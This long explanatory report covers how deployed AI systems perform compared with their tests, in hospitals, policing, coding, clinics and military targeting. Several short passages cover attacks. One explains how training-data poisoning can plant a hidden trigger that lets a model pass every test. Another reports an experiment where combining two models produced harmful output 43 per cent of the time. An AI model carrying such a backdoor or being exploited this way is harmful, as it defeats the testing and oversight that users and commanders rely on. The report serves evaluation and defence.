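Hospitals have better evidence because they can check outcomes afterwards. Epic Systems, whose records software many American hospitals use, sells a model that warns of sepsis. The first version was a fairly simple statistical formula that calculated a risk score from information such as laboratory results and medication.

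Researchers usually judge such a model by the ranking measure that Kwong and colleagues used for their kidney model. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure. Epic reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined independent studies covering 922,754 cases and found a score of 0.65, with a 95% interval of 0.61 to 0.70 that lies entirely below Epic's range.

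Some developers' figures hold up better. The same review examined Epic's model for predicting unplanned readmissions. Epic had reported 0.73 from one site, and the independent studies averaged 0.70, although three of the five had serious risks of bias. Applying a standard discount to every figure a developer publishes would therefore be wrong.

The sepsis model's performance also varies widely around its average from hospital to hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports independent results from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Some of this spread may come from how researchers evaluate the model. It recalculates each patient's risk throughout the stay, and many researchers judge it by the patient's highest risk score. If that score comes after a doctor has already started treatment, it still counts as a correct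 warning, even though it came too late to help.

The number of alarms matters more to a nurse than how well the model ranks patients. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a study of two emergency departments in Houston, cites earlier research on admitted patients. In that research, the model at its standard setting flagged 33 per cent of patients with sepsis, and only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. For every 100 patients with sepsis, it would therefore miss 67 and flag about 275 people, about 242 of them wrongly.

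Epic then changed the model's inputs and its definition of sepsis, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it, the medical news outlet STAT reported in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital stays in four large American health systems. This version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, far above the first version's average. The two versions were tested on different patients, so the comparison isn't exact, but much of the improvement is probably real.

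Version 2 still produced many alerts, most of them false, and its performance varied widely between institutions. A model can rank patients well and still raise mostly false alarms if few patients have the condition. The share of flagged patients who are truly ill is:

share correct = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + false alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose a model flags 80 per cent of patients who develop sepsis (its sensitivity) and 10 per cent of those who don't (its false alarm rate). In a ward where 10 per cent of patients develop sepsis (the prevalence), 47 per cent of its alarms are correct. In a ward where the prevalence is 2 per cent, a model with the same sensitivity and false alarm rate is correct in 14 per cent of its alarms. A hospital can do this calculation before buying the model, but it needs a silent trial to find out whether the sensitivity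 and false alarm rate hold for its own patients.

### Face recognition in the street

Laboratory tests of face recognition give very low error rates. In 2018 NIST found that the best program failed in about 0.2 per cent of searches of a database of 12 million people, but the photographs were mostly posed. Police cameras in the street film people who are moving, looking down or half hidden by others, and most of these people aren't on any watchlist.

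Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the Metropolitan Police's early facial recognition trials in London and published their findings in 2019. Of the 42 matches they could assess, they could confirm only eight as correct. The police said the system made about one false alert per 1,000 faces. Both figures can be true because the police divided the errors by everyone who walked past, while the researchers looked only at people the system had matched. Anyone deciding whether to stop a person after an alert needs the researchers' figure.

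In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, published a better-controlled trial of newer software. About 400 volunteers whose faces were on the watchlist walked past the cameras among the public during police deployments, so the testers knew who the system should recognise. At the recommended setting, it recognised 89 per cent of them. About one passer-by in 6,000 would set off a false alert with 10,000 people on the watchlist, falling to about one in 60,000 with 1,000 people, because the software would compare each face with fewer others.

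Suppose 60,000 people walk past and ten of them are on the longer watchlist. The system would produce about nine correct alerts and ten false ones, so about half its alerts would be wrong. If the same ten people were on the shorter watchlist instead, nine alerts in ten would be correct. The length of the watchlist is therefore as important an operating condition as the lighting. The sensitivity setting also matters, because the laboratory found no statistically significant differences between ethnic groups at the recommended setting, but at lower settings Black people were more likely to set off false alerts.

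The Metropolitan Police has since reported that it scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, and that ten of the 2,077 resulting alerts were false. That is about one false alert per 300,000 faces. This rate is much lower than the laboratory's, but the police used a stricter setting, at which the laboratory's trial had produced no false alerts. In this case, the operational trial was a good guide to false alerts in service. The police can't calculate from their own records how many wanted people the cameras missed, so they would need volunteers again to check whether the 89 per cent still holds.

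A good result for one system doesn't carry over to another. In December 2025 the Home Office published the laboratory's tests of the program police used to compare faces in existing pictures with the national database. At one setting, the program wrongly returned a match in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people.

### Does the better system stay better?

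Famous cases may exaggerate how often results fail to carry over, since a model that works in a second hospital seldom makes news. Computer scientists have therefore looked for patterns across many models and datasets. In 2021, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published WILDS, a collection of ten datasets in which the training and test data differ in ways found in real applications. One contains microscope images of tissue from several hospitals. A standard model detected tumours with 93 per cent accuracy on new images from the hospitals that supplied its training data, but only 70 per cent on images from another hospital. Training methods designed for such differences did not reliably close the gaps in performance.

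When conditions change, the ranking of models often changes less than their scores. Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, the image recognition contest, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the best models on the old test were nearly always the best on the new one. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern across hundreds of models and several kinds of change in the data, including satellite images from later years and wildlife photographs from new locations. When they plotted accuracy on the changed data against accuracy on the original data, using suitably stretched scales, the models fell close to a straight line, a pattern they called "accuracy on the line".

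This would be convenient for a buyer. The recogniser that did best in Scotland would probably also do best in Norway, and a few trials in Norway might be enough to find the line and estimate how the other recognisers would do there.

But the pattern has exceptions, some of which Miller and colleagues reported. On the tissue images from WILDS, models with nearly the same ordinary accuracy performed very differently at the new hospital. Teney and colleagues later found real datasets on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse after the shift. This can happen if a model improves its ordinary accuracy by learning a shortcut that fails elsewhere, such as a hospital's particular tissue stain.

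In 2025 Salaudeen and colleagues showed that averages can hide such failures. They searched standard shifted test sets for groups of images that didn't follow the usual relationship. In some test sets, models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse on a group containing more than half of the images. Because the researchers looked for such groups deliberately, their results don't show how often a user would meet one by chance. The results do show that a straight-line relationship across a whole test set is poor evidence about any particular condition within it, so a rescue service that expects mostly snow needs to compare recognisers in snow.

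Newer models have also changed what counts as a shift. In 2021 OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, kept much more of its accuracy on unusual images than conventional models with the same ImageNet score. Many current image models learn from similarly broad collections, which may already include snow, jungle and drawings, so they are less likely to fail just because the background has changed. This advantage may be much smaller for military sensors, because the internet contains few infrared pictures of missile launchers. Testers also find it harder to identify unfamiliar conditions if the developer doesn't publish the training data.

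### An opponent that reacts

Reweighting test results by the expected weather assumes that the conditions a system meets don't depend on where it fails. This is reasonable when nobody chooses the conditions, but an opponent can break the assumption. If a recogniser often fails to identify tanks in snow, an opponent who learns of the weakness can wait for snow before moving them.

Suppose a recogniser finds 95 per cent of vehicles in the open, 60 per cent beside woods and 30 per cent under nets (invented figures). It finds about 62 per cent overall if the vehicles are spread equally among the three, but only 30 per cent if the opponent discovers the pattern and puts every vehicle under a net. The lowest success rate is therefore a better forecast than the average against an opponent who can freely choose where to put vehicles. In practice, a vehicle under a net can't easily move or fire, so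 a recogniser that forces the enemy to keep vehicles hidden may be useful even when it finds few of them.

Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. He expects it to work better in large offensives, where vehicles are in the open. This is one manufacturer's estimate, not a measured result, but it suggests that a trial against uncovered vehicles would overstate performance for much of the war.

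Opponents can also create conditions that the test didn't include. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) lists camouflage, concealment and deception among the ways to attack an AI system without breaking into its computers, and predicts that methods of attack will evolve rapidly. If the enemy changes its methods every six weeks and a test report takes three months, the report will describe methods that are two changes old. The jamming trials in Alaska had the same limitation.

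Retraining helps against new methods, but if the new data come from places the opponent controls, the opponent can influence what the model learns. An attacker who reaches the training data may even plant a hidden trigger, so that the model works normally in every test and fails only when the trigger appears. The National Academies consider it impractical to test for all possible triggers. They recommend protecting the data and running a monitor that detects falling performance. Testers can then check the monitor by deliberately making the model fail.

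Armed forces have a better reason than hospitals to withhold detailed test results, because an opponent could use them. A rescue team can use a table of success rates in clear weather, haze and snow to decide when to fly. If a similar table were published for a military recognition system, the enemy could use it to decide where to hide. However, secrecy can also conceal that a system doesn't work.

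### What testers can sample beforehand

Testers can test the effect of a change before fielding a system if they can identify and reproduce the change. For example, they can fit the second sensor, fly directly overhead, visit another hospital or lengthen the watchlist. Most of the failures in this section involved such changes. The people who chose the Air Force program's training data could have known that missiles look different from above, and Maven's developers could have known that the terrain in the Philippines includes jungle.

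Slow changes are harder to sample because a trial of a few weeks ends before they happen. The National Academies cite dirt building up on sensors and landscapes changing in satellite images. Testers can imitate some of these changes by fitting a worn lens or using pictures from earlier years. They can also rerun old trials before installing a sensor's new software, since even a routine update can alter the data. Users have to catch the rest by monitoring performance themselves after fielding, because models do not reliably detect unfamiliar input.

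Testers can't sample an opponent's future methods. A red team can try the methods it knows and invent some new ones. Defeating the system proves that it has a weakness, but if the team fails, the result covers only the attacks it could think of with the time and equipment it had. A test against an opponent therefore needs a recorded date and a plan for repeating it.

Even a predictable change can be impossible to sample if nobody has kept recordings of it. When the Maven team tried to build a system to recognise submarines, it found that the Navy wiped the hard drives on its P-8 patrol aircraft after every mission. The Navy agreed to supply the data only after some resistance.

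## What changes when people use the system?

Even complete recordings from the Navy's patrol aircraft would not show what a crew does when the software marks a submarine. The crew might act on the mark, ignore it, or spend ten minutes checking it and miss something else. Performance in service depends on the users and their routines as well as the system, so the same software can do well with one group and badly with another.

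### A chatbot that knew the answer

Some of the clearest evidence comes from a randomised trial of medical advice, described in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*. Researchers gave nearly 1,300 people online a medical scenario written by doctors. One scenario involved a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out, and another a new mother who is constantly breathless and exhausted. Participants had to name the likely conditions and choose what to do, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital. Some used a chatbot, while a control group used their usual sources, such as an online search.

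*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean and colleagues, 2026) compares these people with the language models working alone. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. When tested alone, they received the whole scenario as text.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

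The control group did no worse than the chatbot users on either measure, and was better at naming conditions.

Transcripts show that the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 65 to 73 per cent of conversations, depending on the model. So about 25 points of the drop in accuracy came from participants leaving out details the model needed or describing them misleadingly. About 35 more came from participants not picking the right condition out of the reply, which often mixed good suggestions with bad ones. A chatbot that asks more questions might reduce the loss from missing or misleading details, but it would do little to help people pick the right condition.

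Small differences in wording also changed the chatbot's advice. Two participants described almost the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

The researchers also found that neither high benchmark scores nor trials with simulated patients predicted these results, according to EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?* Simulated patients are language models playing patients, and they evidently leave out less information, or understand more, than people do. This is a good reason for projects such as FRAME to run human and automated sessions side by side.

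The participants weren't ill. Real patients can feel where the pain is and answer questions the scenario doesn't cover, but they may also be frightened or in a hurry. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better with the public, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current chatbots. To measure the gap for a new model, a developer has to run the test again with people.

Users with medical training can benefit much more from a chatbot. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly assigned 68 students to diagnose cases with or without a language model. Those with the model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without it. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3 per cent of the students with the model were correct and none of the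 others were. Medical students know which findings to report and can judge whether a suggestion fits. This may explain why the results differ from those of the Oxford trial, but the two trials also used different cases, so comparing them can't confirm that explanation.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Trained staff can still have trouble with a system that doesn't suit their workplace. Google developed software that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. It had matched specialists on stored photographs, with sensitivity and specificity above 90 per cent. Thailand has too few specialists to read all its screening photographs quickly, so patients could wait up to ten weeks for a result that the software could give in about ten minutes.

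For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), Emma Beede and colleagues at Google watched and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics in 2018 and 2019. Only two clinics had a dedicated screening room that staff could darken. Elsewhere, ambient light made patients' pupils shrink, and the photographs came out dim or blurred. As a sensible precaution, the software did not grade unclear images, but it rejected 21 per cent of the 1,838 images from the first six months.

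If rejections were independent, 38 per cent of patients would have had an image of at least one eye rejected (1 − 0.79²). The real share was probably lower, because a bright room affects the images of both eyes. The study's rules required patients with a rejected image to see a specialist at another site, even if the retina looked healthy to the nurse. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because they feared sending them on an unnecessary trip.

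The software also needed an internet connection. At some clinics an image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, which held up the queue. When one clinic lost its connection for two hours, it screened about 100 patients instead of the usual 200.

These problems would not have appeared in the laboratory accuracy figures, which came from existing photographs. The software may still have read the photographs it accepted correctly. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues tested this in nine clinics of Thailand's national screening programme (*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*, 2022). Among 7,651 patients, the software detected 91.4 per cent of sight-threatening cases, while specialists who read the same images detected 84.8 per cent. Its specificity was 95.4 per cent, almost the same as theirs.

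The software's laboratory accuracy therefore carried over to the clinics, but they still had to refer 31.5 per cent of patients for signs of disease, unreadable images or poor eyesight. A health service that planned hospital appointments from the software's accuracy alone would have provided too few appointments. The study had no comparison group without the software, so it can't show whether immediate results saved anyone's sight.

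### Penda Health: fewer errors on paper

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, changed its AI Consult software after seeing how staff used it. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship. AI Consult sends the officer's notes to a language model that looks for mistakes.

In the first version, from February 2024, officers had to click a button to get advice. Penda's reviewers scored the replies in 100 visits and rated 85 good or outstanding and none unsafe. Yet officers used the tool in only about 60 per cent of visits and often didn't act on correct advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes Penda's redesigned version, which checks the notes automatically and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Officers can ignore a yellow signal but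 must read a red one before they continue.

Penda ran into several problems that a test of the model on finished medical records would not have revealed. Much of the redesign concerned timing. Penda first considered checking the notes when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The tool now checks each part of the record as the officer finishes it. Early versions also gave too many red alerts for incomplete medical histories, so Penda relaxed the threshold. Another fault caused a loop in which acknowledging one alert triggered a check of a half-written note, which produced another alert.

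Korom and colleagues compared visits to officers who had the tool with visits to officers who didn't, 39,849 in all. Independent physicians who rated the notes found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool, or one fewer visit with a diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer with a treatment error for every 14. On follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, against 4.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, which made the model.

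Researchers outside both organisations then led a randomised trial, although some of Penda's staff took part. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly gave the tool to 52 of 103 officers, who between them saw 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits with the same symptoms, need for emergency care and missed diagnoses. Doctors judged each possible failure without knowing which group the patient was in.

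Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients with the tool and 2.0 per cent without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. Adjustment mattered because the two groups were spread differently across clinics, with one clinic supplying 23 per cent of the patients in the AI group but only 9 per cent of the others. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures but could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions or deaths would probably have taken more than 100,000 patients.

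The improvement in the notes persisted. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74 per cent higher with the tool, and those of an appropriate treatment plan were 71 per cent higher. However, officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may be in what they wrote rather than what they did. The tool added little work, and the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. It also reduced antibiotic spending by about 15 US cents per patient, while the model cost about 4 cents.

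Penda therefore has good evidence that its officers record better decisions with the tool, but it does not yet have good evidence that its patients recover better. Its clinics already had regular audits and electronic records, so the tool may have had less to improve there than it would elsewhere.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

Penda's officers all said that the tool had improved their care, but users' impressions can be badly wrong. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found this in a trial of experienced programmers in early 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 tasks that needed doing, and the researchers randomly allowed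 or forbade AI for each.

The programmers in METR's study expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, but it increased their time by 19 per cent, with a 95% interval from 2 to 39 per cent. Afterwards they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20 per cent, so METR would have got even the direction of the effect wrong if it had relied on a questionnaire.

That result applies to the tools of February to June 2025, which are long out of date. In August 2025, METR started a second trial with 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reports that the ten returning programmers took 18 per cent less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The 47 new participants took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

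METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, which also paid less than the first one. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One described avoiding jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a programmer has ten four-hour tasks that AI doesn't speed up and one 20-hour task that it cuts to two hours. The whole list takes 60 hours without AI and 42 with it, a saving of 30 per cent. If the programmer withholds the long task from the trial, the trial will show no saving.

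Time was also hard to measure in the trial, because some programmers ran several AI agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy. An average can also hide large differences between tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, estimated a speedup of 6 per cent overall but 12 per cent on tasks where the programmers had expected AI to help a lot, which suggests they had some idea of when to use it.

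METR then ran a survey, and in May it reported that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI (METR, 2026). Respondents put the increase in the value of their work lower, at a median of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. For March 2025, they estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable, although the first trial had measured a slowdown at about that time. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the trial had different participants and measured speed rather than value. But METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between people's estimates and the measured results, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Neither the survey nor the second trial gives a reliable figure for the effect of the tools programmers use now.

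### Relying on advice too much or too little

Over-reliance means following a system's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. A simple formula shows how both affect the result. If a is the share of cases in which the system is right, and users who reject right advice always go wrong, then:

share of right decisions = a × (share of right advice accepted) + (1 − a) × (share of wrong advice corrected)

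Suppose one crew is trusting. It accepts 95 per cent of right advice but corrects only 20 per cent of wrong advice. Another is sceptical, accepting 80 per cent of right advice and correcting 70 per cent of wrong advice. With these invented figures, the crews make the following shares of right decisions:

| | System right in 90% of cases | System right in 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting crew | 87.5% | 65% |
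| Sceptical crew | 79% | 76% |

Whether trusting a system helps or hurts its users depends on how often it is right. A crew that learns to trust a recogniser in clear weather may keep trusting it in snow, where it is less accurate. The crew's performance then falls by 22.5 points, compared with only 3 for a crew that is sceptical of the recogniser. Testers can't predict either drop from the recogniser's accuracy alone.

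Experiments confirm that experts can trust AI systems too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 per cent of the X-rays correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20 per cent right and the most experienced 46 per cent. No patient's health was at stake, so the radiologists may have taken less care than they would at work.

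In the Penda trial, by contrast, officers often didn't fully follow good advice. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 cases in which the tool gave a red alert. The experts judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 of them. Officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the experts considered 716 of these decisions unjustified. Even if those 716 included every case of full adherence, officers followed the advice only partly or not at all in the other 521. The experts read the notes without meeting the patients, so officers may sometimes have had good reasons that the notes don't mention. Still, a better model would achieve little if officers continued to leave so much good advice unused.

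Workload affects both problems. Checking advice takes time, so busy users may accept all of it or dismiss all of it. Penda found that clinicians could start ignoring alerts if the tool gave too many. A system can also create other work, as it did for Thai nurses who had to retake photographs. Testers should therefore time the whole job, including correcting mistakes and finishing tasks that users put off while dealing with the system.

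### Why short trials mislead

People change how they work as they get used to a system. At Penda, the tool's effect grew after managers began actively encouraging its use. Officers also learned from it, and the share of visits in which their first attempt triggered a red alert fell from 45 to 35 per cent during the study. A two-week trial would have missed most of this benefit.

Using AI may also make people worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find polyps in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous polyp in 28.4 per cent of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it afterwards. They may have become less attentive without the software's prompts. However, the study wasn't a randomised trial, so the patients may have differed between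 the two periods. If the AI caused the decline, doctors at a hospital whose software fails could find polyps less often than they did before the hospital adopted it.

Users may also trust a system too much after a trial if its errors are rare. If a system gives wrong advice once in 100 cases and each user handles 50 cases, about 60 per cent of users will never see it fail. The Air Force's two-week DASH sprints are too short to reveal habits of relying on the system. A longer trial could measure these habits by planting known errors, withdrawing the tool on some days and repeating the measurements after several months. Some of these tests can be done only in training, because it would be wrong to plant a false diagnosis in a real patient's record.

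### The Minab school strike

Failures outside the software can be very serious, as the war in Iran shows. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the dead at 156, including 120 children, though other counts differ. US officials quoted in the press have acknowledged American involvement. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November, so what is publicly known about the causes comes mostly from unnamed sources.

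The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to Air Force Times, the building had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated them between 2013 and 2016, and the school had its own website. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that an American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019. The analyst recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database, which still listed the building as military.

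The same article cites a report that the images used for the strike were seven years old. Images from 2019 should already have shown the wall, so their age can't be the whole explanation, since someone also had to notice the wall and correct the database.

Other reports describe decisions made shortly before the strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The warnings were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that cites people involved in the Pentagon's review. They said that Maven had recommended the site as a target, that some staff at US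 Central Command had trusted its recommendations too much, and that specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site. Bloomberg linked the specialists' absence partly to staff cuts.

The software's role is disputed. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) is stronger than its summary, which lists reliance on Maven alongside outdated intelligence and reduced staffing. Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) cites sources who in March blamed the people who had compiled the target list over many years. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence its software was at fault. These accounts may be compatible. If people left a wrong entry in the database, Maven could have processed it as designed, and staff could have trusted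 the recommendation because it came from Maven.

No one has established what part a language model played in the strike, either. Anthropic's Claude was one component of Maven. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helped to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

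Some critics blame the pace of the campaign. Arquilla, in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, divides a day by about 500 targets and gets just under three minutes for each. This doesn't show how long each review took, because many people work in parallel, and Albergotti's sources said that reviewers would normally have looked at a fixed site like this in the day or two before a strike. Review time per target may still have been too short.

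A test of recognition accuracy could not have revealed any of the main alleged faults:

| Alleged fault | Why a recognition test would miss it | A test that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated images and records | Testers supply their own images and labels | Compare a sample of entries in the live database with current images |
| A correction that never reached the target database | The recogniser doesn't handle analysts' notes | Enter a correction in one tool and see whether planners receive it |
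| Officials who bypassed warnings | The test involves no officials | Rehearse the first day of a war at full pace and count the overridden warnings |
| Staff who trusted recommendations too much | The test scores the software's output, not the users' decisions | Plant wrong recommendations and count how many the staff catch |
| No assessment by civilian-harm specialists | The test doesn't cover staffing | Run the exercise with only the staff who would be available in war |

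A recognition test might have shown whether software could spot the new wall and separate entrance by comparing old and new pictures. Albergotti's sources said reviewers could have asked for such a comparison if something looked wrong, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Even software with a perfect score on that test would not have helped if nobody ran it on this site.

The exercises in the table would need no new technology, and armed forces already rehearse operations with their own staff. But the exercises can't cover every error, so checks after real strikes matter too. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. He argued that without such checks, a military can't tell whether its AI tools are making things better or worse. The Pentagon has investigated Minab,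 but until it publishes the findings, outsiders can't judge how much each alleged fault contributed.

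## Can tests before fielding cover AI agents and systems that keep changing?

When a headquarters rehearses a day of war with its targeting software, it learns how one version of the software behaves with one staff. The result stays useful as long as the software stays much the same. That is doubtful for an AI agent, which pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and keeping a memory. In June 2026 the Department of War launched Agent Network, a project whose agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. In its announcement, the department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

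In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined whether current methods can back up such a promise. They took 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO ones, and identified what each practice assumes about the system under test. They also interviewed a dozen specialists. They found eight assumptions, which they sort into four groups, and argue that agents weaken all eight.

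| Group | What established tests assume | Why an agent may not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can describe the system's behaviour, inputs and connections in advance | It makes up sequences of actions, chooses its own sources and may gain new tools after approval |
| Stability | Repeated trials sample the same process, results hold until someone declares a change, and the goal stays fixed | Early differences alter later steps, memory builds up without any software update, and priorities can shift |
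| Composability | Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Each agent works from text that another agent wrote during the run |
| Supervisability | A person understands the system well enough, and has enough time, to stop it | Its behaviour changes during service, and it may produce decisions faster than the staff can review them |

Specifiability matters because testers can't try every input, so they sort inputs into classes that should produce the same kind of behaviour and try a few from each, as the rescue service did with clear weather, haze and snow. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that recommends how to allocate forces. It might propose moving a maintenance unit between two support areas, or reassigning the main force's screening unit an hour before the attack. Both proposals reassign one unit, so testers could easily put them in the same class and try only the harmless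 one.

### Claim, evidence and argument

An assurance case is a structured argument linking test evidence to a claim that a system is fit for a stated use. For the moorland recogniser, the claim might be that version 3.2 will lead crews to a missing person within an hour in at least 90 per cent of clear daytime searches next winter. The evidence is the 855 successes in 900 test searches. The case also needs reasons to think those searches are a fair guide to next winter, such as that the crews, drone and software will be the same and that the volunteers lay where lost walkers tend to be.

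According to Richard and colleagues, agents mainly weaken the argument linking the evidence to the claim. The claim can be clear and the evidence genuine, but if the agent has gained a database and a month of memories since the test, it is no longer the system that passed. The paperwork may then meet every requirement without giving anyone a good reason to expect the tested behaviour in the field.

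If an agent carries memories from one run to the next, the runs aren't independent. With a correlation of only 0.05 between every pair of runs, 300 runs estimate the success rate about as precisely as 19 independent runs would (300 ÷ (1 + 299 × 0.05)). Testers can avoid this by wiping the memory before each run, but then they are testing an agent without the memory it will have in service.

### A planning agent in a headquarters

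One of the paper's five hypothetical scenarios is a planning agent, similar to the DASH tools but more ambitious. A commander gives it a campaign objective. Over an extended planning cycle, it proposes courses of action, stores its earlier proposals and revises them as the enemy moves or the weather changes. It has three subagents model supplies, strikes and intelligence collection, then combines their outputs.

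If two staffs give the agent the same problem, they will probably get different plans even if neither makes a mistake, because each step builds on the one before. A tester who scores a single plan therefore learns little about the agent, and has to run the same problem many times to find out how much the plans vary in quality and how long they take.

After a month in service, the agent's memory holds old options that influence its new ones, so the agent may plan differently from the copy that passed testing. Nothing prompts a retest, because nobody has installed new software. The agent also reorders its priorities when new intelligence arrives. Testers can't tell from the new plan alone whether the agent responded sensibly to the intelligence or misread the commander's intent, because either can lead to the same plan.

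Each subagent's plan can be valid by itself and still conflict with another's, and the conflict appears only when the agent merges them. In an invented example, the supply plan keeps a brigade near a port until Friday, while the strike plan moves it on Wednesday. Officers in a human headquarters would probably have noticed this while talking to one another, but the agent has replaced that conversation. The officer who approves the merged plan has to find the conflict instead, and people often accept advice from a system that is usually right.

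Supervisors can also change what a system is able to do. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security says that when DARPA moved its dogfighting program from simulation to a real aircraft, test pilots switched it off in response to many of the novel manoeuvres that had excited people in simulation. A test without those pilots would have measured performance that nobody could use.

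There is some direct evidence that components that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which attacks on either of two models alone succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time. An attacker who used both models together got harmful output 43 per cent of the time. The attacker combined them deliberately, so the figure doesn't estimate how often a planning agent would go wrong by accident.

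Richard and colleagues acknowledge that most of the paper's case is inference. They compared descriptions of agents with descriptions of tests, and did not try out an agent in a headquarters. Their public sources leave out classified methods and much of the informal skill of experienced testers. Some of the problems also apply to human staffs, which write different plans from one another, remember old ones and sometimes misread their commander. Armed forces still learn a lot about these staffs from exercises. A stronger reason to treat agents differently is that many copies can share one fault, and a single update can change all of them overnight.

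### Claims that tests could still support

Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented methods can't support a broad claim such as "this planning agent is safe". They think several narrower claims could be supported if the methods for testing them mature.

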